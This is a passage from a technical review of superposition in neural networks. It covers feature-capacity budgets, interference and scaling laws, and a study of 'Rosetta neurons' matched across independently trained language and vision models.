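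While those experiments varied how rare the features were, *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) varied the number of neurons and kept the number of features at 512. Its networks received 64 random mixtures of the features and had to recover the original features with a single layer of neurons. To measure selectivity, the paper divided each neuron's largest response to a single feature by the sum of its responses to all features, and counted the neuron as monosemantic if the result was above 0.999.

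Adding neurons increased the number of monosemantic neurons, but their share peaked at 512 neurons, one per feature, and then fell. The researchers suspect that more training would have made this drop somewhat smaller in the largest networks. Still, the number and the share can move in opposite directions even when the features stay the same, which should be the easiest case for the efficient-coding prediction.

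Jermyn and colleagues also compared ordinary networks with networks whose biases started out negative to encourage monosemantic neurons. The more monosemantic networks had slightly higher losses with 256 to 512 neurons and slightly lower losses with more than 512. This fits the idea that networks mix features because they have too few neurons, but it isn't the whole explanation, since networks with 1,024 neurons could reach the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons, depending on the learning rate.

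### A budget for feature capacity

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, give a way to calculate how much of a dimension each feature has to itself. The capacity of feature i is

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The sum in the denominator includes feature i itself. If its direction is perpendicular to all the others, only that term remains and the capacity is 1. Overlap with other features adds to the denominator and lowers the capacity. An ignored feature has a capacity of 0 by convention. Scherlis and colleagues prove that the capacities add up to at most the width m. Once the total reaches m, one feature's capacity can increase only if another's decreases.

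The best way to divide the capacity budget among features depends on marginal benefit, which is how much the loss falls when a feature gets a little more capacity. If two features have capacities between 0 and 1 but different marginal benefits, moving capacity to the one with the higher marginal benefit lowers the loss. At the optimum, all partly represented features therefore have the same marginal benefit. Features with a capacity of 1 have a marginal benefit at least that high but can't take any more capacity. Ignored features have a marginal benefit no higher than that, even for their first increment of capacity. Dividing capacity this way requires diminishing returns. If each increment lowered the loss more than the last, the network would give every feature either a full dimension or nothing.

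Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a small network with squared activations, which has to compute a weighted sum of its squared inputs. If the weight of feature i in that sum is vᵢ (its importance), then

Cᵢ = [(k − 1)vᵢ/t − 2] / (k − 3)

with anything below 0 or above 1 cut off. The threshold t takes whatever value makes the capacities add up to m. The number k is the kurtosis of the feature's values, without the subtraction of 3 that gives *excess* kurtosis. For features whose values are spread evenly around zero when present, k = 1.8/p, so rarer features have higher kurtosis. The formula holds for k above 3, which here means features present less than 60% of the time. More common features never share.

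When features are present 36% of the time, k = 5 and the formula becomes Cᵢ = 2vᵢ/t − 1. The table applies this formula to five features with importances 10, 4, 4, 4 and 2.5.

| Width | Capacity of the most important feature | Capacity of each of the middle three | Capacity of the least important feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

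Most of the added width separates the middle three features, but some goes to a feature that the narrowest layer didn't represent. Partly represented features can therefore have a different cause in a wide layer than in a narrow one, because the wide layer includes features that are missing entirely from the narrow one.

### Width against the number of features

If features are equally important and equally rare, and the network represents all of them and uses its whole budget, each feature gets a capacity of m/n.

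Five features in two dimensions have a capacity of 0.4 each. In a regular pentagon, each direction is 72° from two of the others and 144° from the other two. The squared overlaps are about 0.095 and 0.655, so the denominator is 1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655 = 2.5, and 1/2.5 = 0.4. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) prove that features in this toy model must settle into such evenly balanced arrangements when they use the whole budget.

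If the layer widens to five dimensions and there are still five features, each feature has a capacity of 1 and none interferes with another, but a single neuron can still respond to several features.

If the layer instead doubles to four dimensions and the number of features doubles to ten, the capacity is 0.4 again. One such arrangement is two pentagons in perpendicular planes. Each feature has the same total interference as before, but the mean squared overlap between two features drops from 0.375 to about 0.17 because each feature is now perpendicular to five of the other nine. Someone measuring only average overlap could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the features had become more separate.

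Widening a layer therefore separates its features only if their number grows more slowly than the width. If a layer becomes ten times as wide but represents a hundred times as many features, the average capacity per feature falls to a tenth. The toy model doesn't predict whether the number of features in a language model grows faster or more slowly than the width.

The number of features may also be unlimited. Elhage and colleagues often imagined an infinite list of features with importance falling toward zero, and they left open whether enough scale would eliminate superposition. In a simple case, the capacity formula implies that it would not. Suppose the i-th most important feature has importance 1/i, and every feature is present 1% of the time, so k = 180. In a layer with 1,000 dimensions, about 220 features get a full dimension each, and about 19,500 more share the remaining 780. With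 10,000 dimensions, all of these numbers are ten times as large. The number of features with their own dimension keeps growing as the layer widens, but their share of all represented features stays at about 1.1%. So any particular feature eventually gets its own dimension, while most represented features are in superposition at every size. Elhage and colleagues expected something similar for neurons.

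### Why later features are harder to separate

That calculation assumes all features are equally rare, but the features a network adds as it grows are probably rarer than the ones it already has. When Guo and colleagues gave features unequal frequencies, the model represented more of them as the layer widened, roughly in order from most to least frequent, and each frequent feature took up a larger share of a dimension than a rare one. This makes sense because rare features contribute little to the loss.

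Rare features are also the best candidates for superposition. In the two-feature example, when each feature is active 10% of the time, sharing is best if their importances differ by less than a factor of 17.5. When each is active 1% of the time, that limit rises to 198. In the infinite list, making every feature ten times rarer reduces the number with their own dimension from about 220 to 147 and raises the number that share from 19,500 to about 132,000. A growing network isn't as extreme as this, because its old features don't become rarer. But growth does add rare features, so superposition could increase even if the number of features grew no faster than the width.

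When Jermyn and colleagues used features of unequal frequency, the number of monosemantic neurons kept rising after the loss had leveled off. They suspect that the networks were still learning the rarest features and giving them neurons of their own. Rare features can share neurons with little increase in loss, but a network with enough neurons may still dedicate some to them.

### Computing costs more than storing

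Most of the models above only store features and read them back. If only a few features are present at once, a layer can store n of them in as few as order log n dimensions. But a network also has to compute new features from old ones, such as "buggy JavaScript" from "JavaScript" and "contains a bug". Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that computing features takes many more neurons than storing them.

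Their lower bound comes from counting the bits that a network's parameters must hold. If a network only has to reorder n features, for example so that the first input becomes the seventh output, its parameters have to specify one of n! possible orders. That takes at least log₂ n! bits, which grows like n log n. A layer with m neurons that reads from another m neurons has about m² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, m has to be at least of order √(n log n). The same bound applies to computing n pairwise ANDs, which are features that are present only when two given inputs both are. It holds even if the network is wrong on some fraction of inputs.

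Specifying a reordering of 1,000 features takes about 8,500 bits, and a single square matrix with 8 bits per weight needs at least 33 neurons to store them. A million features take about 18.5 million bits, which requires at least about 1,520 neurons. Multiplying the number of features by 1,000 therefore multiplies the minimum number of neurons by less than 50. In general, m neurons can compute at most on the order of m²/log m features, which is far fewer than they could store but still far more than one per neuron.

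Adler and Shavit also describe a network that comes close to this limit. Each AND is assigned a random set of neurons, which receives both of the AND's inputs. A bias of −1 keeps these neurons inactive when only one input is present and lets them output 1 when both are. Each neuron belongs to many sets, so the design depends on polysemantic neurons, and other ANDs cause stray activations. The network removes these by averaging over each set and discarding small values. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), the design gets its nearly quadratic capacity by thresholding after each stage, which resets small values to 0 and values near 1 to exactly 1. Another design, which has error-correction layers but keeps its values only approximately right, has a proven capacity of only about m^1.5 features.

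It's less clear that ordinary training finds such solutions. Adler and Shavit report that later work found the same technique in small trained networks, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, found no guarantee that gradient training reaches the hand-built designs. The lower bound is sharpest when the outputs must come in a fixed order. The matching design is for yes-or-no features, and the resources it needs grow exponentially with the number present at once. In a different setting, *The Ball and the Box* (2026) derives a capacity that grows exponentially with the ratio of the width to the number of active features.

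The bound allows mixing to increase as networks get larger. Taken at face value, m²/log₂ m means that 1,000 neurons can compute about 100 features per neuron, and 10,000 neurons about 750. The neurons of a network that used its full capacity would therefore become more mixed as it got wider. The bound doesn't require a network to do this, but *Compressed Computation* (2025) argues from the gap between storing and computing that models probably face strong pressure to compress computation into as few neurons as possible.

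Adler and Shavit conclude that the number of parameters is a good estimator of how many features a network computes. Among the language models that Dravid and colleagues studied, the largest has about six times as many parameters per neuron as the smallest. If the number of computed features grew in proportion to the number of parameters, the largest model would also compute about six times as many features per neuron.

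## The view that superposition persists while interference falls

A growing network can keep the same degree of superposition and still make smaller errors, because directions in a wider layer tend to overlap less. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) make the main case for this view in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. They use it to explain neural scaling laws, the finding that a language model's loss falls in a regular way as the model gets larger. They attribute much of the loss to interference from this overlap, which falls as the layers widen.

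### Forcing a network to keep its features

Liu, Liu and Gore used the toy model from the previous section, with up to 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024. Some features were much more common than others. To control how many features a network represented, the researchers varied the weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. A feature's direction survives only if the data strengthen it often enough to offset this shrinkage, so with enough decay the network drops rare features.

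The researchers also reversed the decay, using a rule that moves the length of every feature's vector slightly toward 1 at each step so that no feature can disappear. With ordinary decay, the networks represented about as many features as they had dimensions, which the researchers call weak superposition. The reversed rule led to strong superposition, in which the networks represented every feature.

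In weak superposition, the loss comes from the features the network drops, and is roughly 4/3 times their summed frequencies, where 4/3 is the average squared strength of a feature when it is present. How fast the loss falls with width therefore depends on the data, and it follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls as 1/m^(α − 1), where m is the width. When α is 1.2, doubling the width removes only about 13% of the loss.

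In strong superposition, the network represents every feature, and the loss comes from interference between them. This loss fell roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the network's width, so doubling the width about halved it. This held for three very different distributions of feature frequency, with fitted exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89. The main exception was data with very uneven frequencies (α above about 1.5), where the loss fell faster. Strongly superposed networks also had lower losses than weakly superposed ones of the same width.

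One weakness is that developers don't train language models with the reversed rule. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect that the cross-entropy loss produces strong superposition by itself, but they didn't test this. In the later experiments by Guo and colleagues, where networks were free to drop features, the loss fell as 1/m only once the layer was wide enough to represent every feature. In narrower layers, the loss depended only weakly on width.

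### The least overlap that geometry allows

The 1/m law comes from the Welch bound, a limit on how far apart directions can be. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives a short derivation. For n directions of length 1 in m dimensions, with n larger than m, an n × n table lists the overlap of each direction with every direction, including itself. Every diagonal entry is 1, so the table's eigenvalues add up to n. At most m of them are nonzero, because the directions span at most m dimensions. The sum of their squares is therefore at least n²/m, which it reaches when m eigenvalues all equal n/m.

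That sum also equals the sum of all the squared entries in the table. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal leaves at least n²/m − n, or n(n − m)/m, for the n(n − 1) overlaps between different directions. The average squared overlap is therefore at least

(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

and the largest squared overlap can't be smaller than the average.

For 10,000 directions in 100 dimensions, this is 9,900/(100 × 9,999), or about 0.0099. For 100,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, it is about 0.00099. Both layers have 100 features per dimension, so the average feature capacity can't exceed 0.01 in either, but the minimum squared overlap is ten times lower in the wider layer. When features far outnumber dimensions, the bound is close to 1/m and depends very little on the exact number of features.

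A layer can always reach this minimum on average, but its largest overlap can reach it only if all the overlaps are equal in size. That is impossible for more than m(m + 1)/2 directions in m dimensions, or 5,050 directions in 100 dimensions. In line with this limit, roughly m²/2 of the more common features in the toy networks had overlaps near the minimum, while the rarer ones overlapped more.

Random directions already get most of this benefit. Their average squared overlap in m dimensions is 1/m, or 0.01 when m is 100, which is barely above the minimum. This makes the argument robust, but it also means that a 1/m trend in a trained model's overlaps is weak evidence of what the model has learned.

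### How many features are active at once

Several features are usually active at once, and their interference adds up. Guo and colleagues approximate the variance of the error in a reading as the product of the number of active features, their average squared strength, and the average squared overlap.

The table applies this to the two layers above, assuming that every active feature has strength 1 and that errors follow a bell curve. The last column counts absent features whose readings would exceed 0.5.

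| Width | Features | Active at once | Typical error in a reading | Absent features that read above ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.31 | about 560 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 10 | 0.10 | almost none |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 | 0.31 | about 5,600 |

With ten features active in each layer, the wider layer produces almost no false readings, even though it has ten times as many features to confuse. If it also has ten times as many active features, its typical error is as large as the narrower layer's. A network can suppress many of the false readings with a negative bias, but this also weakens the true ones.

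Liu and colleagues varied the average number of active features from 1 to about 7 and found that the loss rose roughly in proportion to it. Guo and colleagues tested larger numbers and found that the loss rose roughly with the square of the number of active features in layers wide enough to represent every feature. Both teams held this number fixed when they measured how the loss changes with width, so the 1/m law describes the case where a wider network finds no more features in each input than a narrow one.

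The assumption that the number of active features stays constant is doubtful for language models, because a larger model probably detects more features in the same text. The larger Gemma 3 models did need many more neurons per token than the smaller ones, though this isn't conclusive because neurons aren't features.

In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) studied a version of the toy model that only has to identify which features are present. They prove that if features appear at random, suitable directions can handle on the order of m/log n active features. In the worst case, where the layer has to succeed on every possible combination, the guaranteed number grows only about as fast as the square root of m. From the narrow layer in the table to the wide one, the guaranteed number grows about eightfold in the random case and about threefold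 in the worst case.

Worst-case interference matters when someone is trying to fool the network. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) links interference to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input that cause a wrong answer. The paper cites evidence that larger models tend to resist such attacks only slightly better. This would make sense if average interference falls with width while attackers can still find combinations of features that interfere badly. But robustness depends on many other things, so this is weak evidence either way.

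### Tests on language models

Liu and colleagues tested their account on real models by treating each token in the vocabulary as a feature. A language model's output matrix has one vector per token, and the model scores each possible next token by comparing the final state of the residual stream with that token's vector. The models must fit more than 50,000 token vectors into at most a few thousand dimensions. None of the vectors had shrunk to zero, so the models were in strong superposition by the researchers' definition.

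The toy model uses squared error, while language models use cross-entropy, so the researchers also had to argue that the 1/m law carries over. If the final state points exactly along the vector for the correct token, each wrong token gets a score proportional to its overlap with that vector. Positive and negative overlaps largely cancel, and the remainder depends more on the data than on the model's size. The main width-dependent part of the loss is then proportional to the *squared* overlaps, which fall as 1/m.

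They examined four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap between token vectors fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width, although they call the data "quite noisy" and didn't fit a line to them. They also measured each model's loss on four collections of text and fitted it as the sum of a term that falls as a power of the width and a term independent of width. The fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04, compared with the theory's prediction of 1.

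Google DeepMind's Chinchilla models gave a similar but less direct result. An earlier analysis had found that their loss falls with the number of parameters to the power 0.35. The number of parameters grows with the width to the power 2.52, so the exponent for width is the product of the two, 0.88 ± 0.06.

The loss measurements are stronger evidence than the overlap measurements. Token frequencies follow a power law with α close to 1, so under weak superposition the loss exponent would be near zero, but the measured exponent is far from zero. The 1/m trend in the overlap measurements would also appear with random token vectors.

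Using tokens as features also leaves untested the most interesting case, where the number of features grows with the model's width. Models in the same family have vocabularies of about the same size, so the wider ones have fewer tokens per dimension. Each position also has only one correct next token, so the argument about the output matrix does not address the case where many features are active at once.

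The rest of the network may work differently from the output matrix. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* concludes that the measurements support a particular interpretation of that matrix but don't identify what drives the loss throughout the model. A better test would be to change the width or the feature statistics and check whether the change in interference predicts the change in loss.

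Evidence that superposition persists elsewhere in large models is mostly indirect. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* notes that sparse autoencoders need larger dictionaries for larger models, which suggests that the number of features grows with model size. But dictionary size is a poor measure of how many features a model has, for the reasons given earlier.

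### Separating width from depth

Wider language models usually have more layers too, so an exponent fitted to width alone may partly reflect depth. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, fitted separate terms for width, depth and the amount of training data to about 200 data points reconstructed from the Chinchilla models. The exponent was 0.98 ± 0.08 for width, even closer to 1 than before, and 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth. They attribute the effect of depth to many layers making similar small corrections, whose errors partly average out. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) objects that this doesn't explain why the layers behave alike.

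This improves the case for a 1/m law, but it doesn't show that interference is the cause. In their position paper *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that generic mechanisms fix the exponents for width, depth and training time, while the data mostly affect the coefficients. They acknowledge that, on the mainstream explanation, models learn common or important features first, and the loss follows a power law because the features' frequencies do. They also concede that the Pythia models cover too narrow a range of sizes for us to learn much about width and depth. The Chinchilla data are better, and the fits look good, but similar exponents can have different causes.

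Even if the 1/m law holds exactly, adding parameters reduces interference less than the tenfold example suggests. The number of parameters is roughly proportional to the number of layers times the square of the width. If width and depth grow in proportion, a model with ten times as many parameters is only about 2.2 times as wide, so the average squared overlap falls by a little more than half. A tenfold fall requires about 1,000 times as many parameters.

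Developers may not widen their largest models much. Liu, Liu and Gore observed in 2025 that models between 70 billion and 700 billion parameters seemed to grow mainly in depth. Extra layers don't change the width m, so the minimum overlap in the residual stream stays about the same. In that range, a model can gain many neurons without its feature directions overlapping less.

### Why cleaner directions don't mean more selective neurons

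All of these results concern the angles between feature directions. As the earlier example of two perpendicular features showed, features can be represented without interfering while every neuron responds to more than one of them. Neurons can even become less selective as interference falls.

Suppose the feature directions in the two layers from the table are random, and each dimension is a neuron. Every neuron then responds at least slightly to every feature. One measure of a neuron's selectivity is the strongest feature's share of the sum of its squared feature weights. That share is about 0.16% in the layer with 100 neurons and 10,000 features, and about 0.02% in the layer with 1,000 neurons and 100,000 features. The larger layer's average squared overlap is ten times lower, but its neurons are about eight times less selective.

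A network doesn't have to arrange its features this way. The wider layer could give each of 100 features its own neuron and spread the other 99,900 across the remaining 900 neurons. A tenth of its neurons would then be perfectly selective, and the average squared overlap could be as low as 0.0011, barely more than the minimum of 0.00099. Someone who measured only the overlap could hardly tell this layer from one in which every neuron is mixed.

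The theory gives no reason to prefer one arrangement over the other, since rotating the toy model's hidden layer doesn't affect the loss. Dravid and colleagues also assume that features outnumber neurons at every model size, but they ask which features are strong enough in a single neuron to reappear in independently trained models.

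## The view that scale produces a selective minority and a mixed majority of neurons

If two networks start from different random weights and both develop a neuron for JavaScript, that neuron probably reflects something in the data rather than an accident of training. Dravid and colleagues used this idea in June 2026 to study how neurons change as networks grow. The gap in selectivity between these shared neurons and the rest widens with size, which is called neuron polarization. They explain it with a model in which features compete for a limited supply of clean neurons.

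### Finding the same neuron in two models

In *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), Dravid and three co-authors introduced the term "Rosetta neuron" for a neuron with a counterpart in another model. They compared vision models on 1,600 computer-generated images and paired two neurons if each was among the other's five nearest neighbors. The 2026 study more strictly requires each neuron to be the other's single nearest neighbor.

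To compare two language models, the researchers run the same text through both and record every neuron's activation at every position. They then compute the Pearson correlation between each neuron u in one model and each neuron v in the other:

sim(u, v) = (1/T) Σₜ [(uₜ − μᵤ)/σᵤ] × [(vₜ − μᵥ)/σᵥ]

Here T is the number of positions, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each neuron's activations. The correlation is high when the two neurons' activations rise and fall on the same inputs, even if one neuron's activations are much larger. Models can split the same text into different tokens, so the researchers compare activations only at the token boundaries that both models share. If one model splits "JavaScript" into two tokens and the other keeps it as one, they average the first model's two activations. For vision models, they resample the activations onto a common grid.

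Suppose neuron A1 in the first model correlates most strongly with B7 in the second, at 0.8. If B7 also correlates most strongly with A1, the two are Rosetta neurons. But if B7 correlates at 0.9 with A4, A1 has no match. The rule sets no minimum correlation, so two neurons can match at 0.3 if neither correlates more strongly with another neuron in the other model.

The language models came from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families. The researchers compared models of similar size on about 10 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. In vision, they compared image-recognition models from the OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio families with image generators, using 50,000 generated images. The vision models had about 80 million to 5 billion parameters. Each neuron in one model must be compared with every neuron in the other, so the computation grows with the square of the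 neuron count. On eight GPUs, the comparison took about half an hour for a pair of models with 100 million parameters and about a day for a pair with 30 billion.

### More matches but a smaller share

In both language and vision, the number of Rosetta neurons grew as a power of N, the total number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many neurons therefore has about three to five times as many Rosetta neurons. Across the range of language models, where N grows 50-fold, their share of all neurons falls to between 14% and 31% of its starting value. The power laws fit the counts closely, with R² around 0.99. The trend was similar for neurons that recurred in three model families.

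Models of different sizes can also differ in family and training data, so the cleanest comparison uses Pythia models that, at each size, differ only in their random seeds. At 14 million parameters, 517 of 3,072 neurons had a match in a model trained from another seed. At 410 million, 5,178 of 98,304 did. The number of matched neurons rose tenfold while their share fell from 17% to 5%, which means the number grew roughly as the total number of neurons to the power 0.66.

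This comparison also used the same number of training tokens for each model, so seeing more text doesn't explain why the larger models had more matches. The larger models had more matches after 2 billion tokens than at the end of training. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), by contrast, neurons with highly correlated activations across five GPT-2 models trained from scratch appeared early and became steadily more common. More than 80% of them were still shared at later checkpoints. The two studies use different models and matching rules, so it's unclear which pattern is more typical.

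Dravid and colleagues ran two more controls to check whether the matching rule could produce the trend. Untrained networks had few matches, and the number didn't grow systematically with size. They also scrambled the order of one trained model's activations, so they were comparing each neuron's response to one piece of text with another neuron's response to a different piece. Only about 20 to 100 matches remained, again with no clear trend.

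If two models had N neurons each and all N² correlations were independent random numbers, about N/2 pairs would match by chance, because a pair only needs the highest correlation in its row and column of the table. The scrambled models probably have far fewer matches than this because neurons within a model share activity patterns, which can make a few neurons the nearest neighbor of many others. The controls are good evidence that the growth depends on shared responses to the same inputs, but measuring how many individual matches in the real comparison are weak or accidental would require a minimum correlation or some other check on each pair.

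The choice of images seems to matter less. When the researchers matched two image-recognition models on generated images instead of real photographs, they found about 93% as many Rosetta neurons, and the two sets overlapped substantially.

### How clean a feature is in one neuron

To explain the slow growth, the researchers assume that a neuron recurs across models when a single feature dominates it. They measure this dominance with an isolation score. For feature r in neuron j, it is

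s = (variance due to r) / (variance due to other features + noise)

Suppose JavaScript accounts for 6 units of a neuron's variance, Korean text for 1, and noise for 1. JavaScript's score in that neuron is 6/2 = 3, and Korean's is 1/7. A feature's overall isolation score is its highest score in any neuron. Like feature capacity, the score falls when other features interfere, but it has no upper limit and is measured in one neuron instead of along a whole direction.

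The score also determines how well two models' neurons should match. If a feature has the same score s in both models, and the rest of the activity in its two neurons is unrelated, the correlation between the neurons is s/(1 + s). A score of 1 gives a correlation of 0.5, and a score of 3 gives 0.75. The rest of the activity is plausibly unrelated if minor features can be packed together in many ways and each model learns a different one.

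A feature counts as clean if its score reaches some threshold τ > 1. No neuron can then be the clean neuron for two features, because each feature would need to contribute more variance than the other.

### A budget for isolation

The researchers treat training as if it divided a limited supply of isolation among the features. Their model has three parts.

A feature's importance is how much the network gains from reading it without interference. When features are ranked from most to least important, the rth feature has importance proportional to r^(−β), with β greater than 1. If β is 2, the tenth feature is a hundredth as important as the first.

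Isolation has diminishing returns. If the feature and the noise both follow bell curves, reading a feature from its neuron leaves 1/(1 + s) of the original uncertainty, measured as variance. Raising s from 0 to 1 halves the uncertainty. The next two halvings require s = 3 and s = 7, so each halving takes twice as much extra isolation as the last. The benefit from feature r is therefore its importance times log(1 + s).

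Finally, the total isolation across all features can't exceed κN, where κ is a constant. A feature's isolation is at most its neuron's variance divided by the noise, and the researchers assume that the neurons' total variance grows no faster than N. They note that this is consistent with standard ways of initializing and normalizing networks.

At the best allocation, a little more isolation would be worth the same for every feature that has any. The marginal benefit for feature r is r^(−β)/(1 + s). Setting this equal to its value at r₀, the rank where isolation reaches zero, gives

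s = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for ranks below r₀, and s = 0 for the rest

The network can still represent a feature with s = 0 as a direction spread over many neurons, even though no single neuron's activation tracks it well.

The budget determines r₀. The total isolation of all the features grows as r₀^β, so r₀ must grow as N^(1/β). The last clean feature is at rank r₀/(1 + τ)^(1/β), a fixed fraction of r₀, so the number of clean features also grows as N^(1/β), which is slower than N because β is above 1. The measured exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 would require β to be between about 1.4 and 2.

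### From ten thousand neurons to a million

If β = 2 and κ = 1, and we treat ranks as continuous, as Dravid and colleagues do, the budget equation becomes (r₀ − 1)² = N. A network with 10,000 neurons then has r₀ = 101, and one with 1,000,000 neurons has r₀ = 1,001. With a threshold of 3, clean features extend to rank r₀/2 in both networks.

| | 10,000 neurons | 1,000,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Clean features | about 50 | about 500 |
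| Clean neurons as a share of all neurons | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Mean isolation of clean features | 197 | 1,997 |
| Median isolation of clean features | about 15 | about 15 |
| Isolation left over per remaining neuron | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| Total isolation per neuron | 1 | 1 |

The number of clean features and their mean isolation both rise about tenfold, while the isolation of the other neurons falls even lower. This is the polarization the researchers predict. But the average isolation per neuron is 1 in both networks because the total budget is fixed at κN, so the model can only redistribute selectivity between neurons. It therefore conflicts with efficient coding, which predicts that the typical neuron becomes more selective under the right conditions.

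Even within the clean group, the typical neuron doesn't become cleaner as the network grows. Any particular feature does, and the isolation of the feature at rank 50 rises from about 3 to about 400. But each larger network also adds barely clean features, which cancel out this improvement at the median. The mean rises only because the top few features reach extreme values.

Those extreme values depend on a generous assumption. Summing over whole ranks, instead of treating rank as continuous, gives the most important feature about 60% of the budget at either network size. A neuron needs variance to isolate a feature, so the neuron for this one would have about 60% of the whole network's variance. In the larger network, that is about 600,000 times the variance of the average neuron.

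The researchers limit the average variance per neuron but not the variance of any one neuron. Suppose we also cap each neuron's variance at 100 times the average. In the example, this caps isolation at 100, so the top features can no longer absorb most of the variance budget, and the rest goes to lower-ranked features. The number of clean features then rises from about 280 in the smaller network to about 28,000 in the larger one. Their share of all neurons no longer falls with size but stays at about 2.8%, and their mean isolation hardly changes.

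The model's main predictions therefore depend on a few neurons becoming enormously more active than the rest as networks grow. Trained networks have some unusually active neurons, but a difference this large would be surprising. A cap that rises with N would give intermediate results. A neuron's variance is easy to measure, so comparing the variance of Rosetta neurons across model sizes would be a good test of this explanation.

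### What the model takes for granted

Dravid and colleagues assume that the number of features is always greater than the number of neurons and grows at least as fast. This follows the view that networks stay in superposition at every size, but it doesn't affect the number of clean features. In the example with a million neurons, only the first 1,000 features are isolated, whether the list ends at 100,000 features or 100 million. The assumption matters for the other neurons because it means they have many remaining features to mix. We can't determine from the measured exponents whether features outnumber neurons.

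The value of β matters more, and the researchers assume it instead of measuring it. They do test the model in simulations with β from 1.5 to 3. For each pair of simulated networks, they calculate the isolation scores the model predicts, build neurons with those scores, and apply the same matching rule as before. The number of matches grows at nearly the predicted rate. This is useful evidence that mutual nearest neighbors can pick out clean features, but it can't confirm that trained networks allocate isolation this way, because the researchers built the predicted scores into the simulated neurons.

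Other papers give rough estimates of how quickly features become less common, which is related to β. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) treats a language model's abilities as separate skills used with different frequencies. From the way loss falls with the number of parameters, it infers that skill frequency falls with rank as a power law with exponent 1.08. It also groups pieces of text that had similar effects on the model's weights, and estimates that the group sizes fall with an exponent of about 1.24, with an uncertainty of 0.2 or more. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measures how often the features in three sparse autoencoders are active. Their frequencies fall with exponents of 1.00 to 1.20 in the middle of the range and more steeply among the rarest features. Their average squared activation falls with exponents of 1.03 to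 1.27.

If β had these values, the number of clean features should grow with an exponent of about 0.8 to 1, faster than the number of Rosetta neurons. This gap may not refute the view, because the rule N^(1/β) is exact only for very large budgets, and growth is slower for small ones. For example, with β = 1.24, 100,000 neurons and κ = 0.01, the exponent is about 0.72 instead of 0.81.

Frequency is also only a proxy for importance. If a rare feature helps the network less each time it occurs, importance falls faster than frequency, and β is higher than these estimates. So a value between 1.4 and 2 is possible, but nobody has measured β independently. The model can produce any exponent below 1 with a suitable β, so matching the exponent of the Rosetta counts is not yet a test of the model.

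### Testing whether the matched neurons are more selective

The researchers measured selectivity directly in three ways and got the same broad result each time, so the evidence for polarization doesn't depend on the allocation model being right.

For language models, they used the vocabulary-based excess kurtosis described earlier. In Pythia, the mean for Rosetta neurons rose with model size, which suggests that these neurons acted on smaller sets of tokens. The mean for the other neurons fell and stayed near zero. OPT and Qwen2.5 showed the same broad pattern.

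The researchers then measured the excess kurtosis of each neuron's input just before the activation function, so they could use the same statistic for Pythia and OpenCLIP. This kurtosis rose with model size for Rosetta neurons and stayed flat or fell slightly for the rest. This is weaker evidence because Rosetta neurons in larger models tend to respond to more specialized text, and rarity alone can raise this kurtosis.

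For vision models, the researchers asked GPT-5.4 to judge whether neurons were monosemantic. They gave it the 20 images that activated each neuron most, with maps of where in each image the neuron was active. For each vision model, it judged five groups of 100 Rosetta neurons and five groups of 100 others. As OpenCLIP models grew, GPT-5.4 rated more of the Rosetta neurons monosemantic and fewer of the others. The trend was similar in DINOv2 and the image generators.

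To check the judge, GPT-5.4, the researchers gave it ten new images and asked which would activate the neuron. Five were the next most activating images, and five came from the bottom half. GPT-5.4 was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so it can usually recognize what a neuron responds to most strongly. The test is less informative about whether the neuron also responds weakly to something else, because neither the 20 original images nor the five positive test images would include such cases. When GPT-5.4 saw more images, it called fewer neurons monosemantic, but the gap between Rosetta neurons and the rest stayed about the same.

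Because selectivity depends on what counts as one feature, the researchers use their measures to compare groups of neurons rather than to judge individual neurons.

Some of the rise in selectivity could be a selection effect, because Rosetta neurons make up a smaller share of larger models. Suppose selectivity follows the same bell curve at every model size, and the matching rule always picks the most selective neurons. If it picks the top 17%, their average selectivity is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. If it picks the top 5%, the average is about 2.1. Rosetta neurons would then look more selective in the larger model even though the overall distribution is the same.

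This can't be the whole explanation. In the bell-curve example, the average of the remaining neurons would also rise, from about 0.3 standard deviations below the mean to 0.1 below, because they would now include some fairly selective neurons that used to count as matches. But in the vocabulary measure and the GPT-5.4 ratings, the remaining neurons became *less* selective. So the population does seem to change, but the rise among Rosetta neurons probably overstates how much more selective an individual neuron becomes. Following the same features across model sizes would separate the two effects.

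### A shift toward code and mathematics

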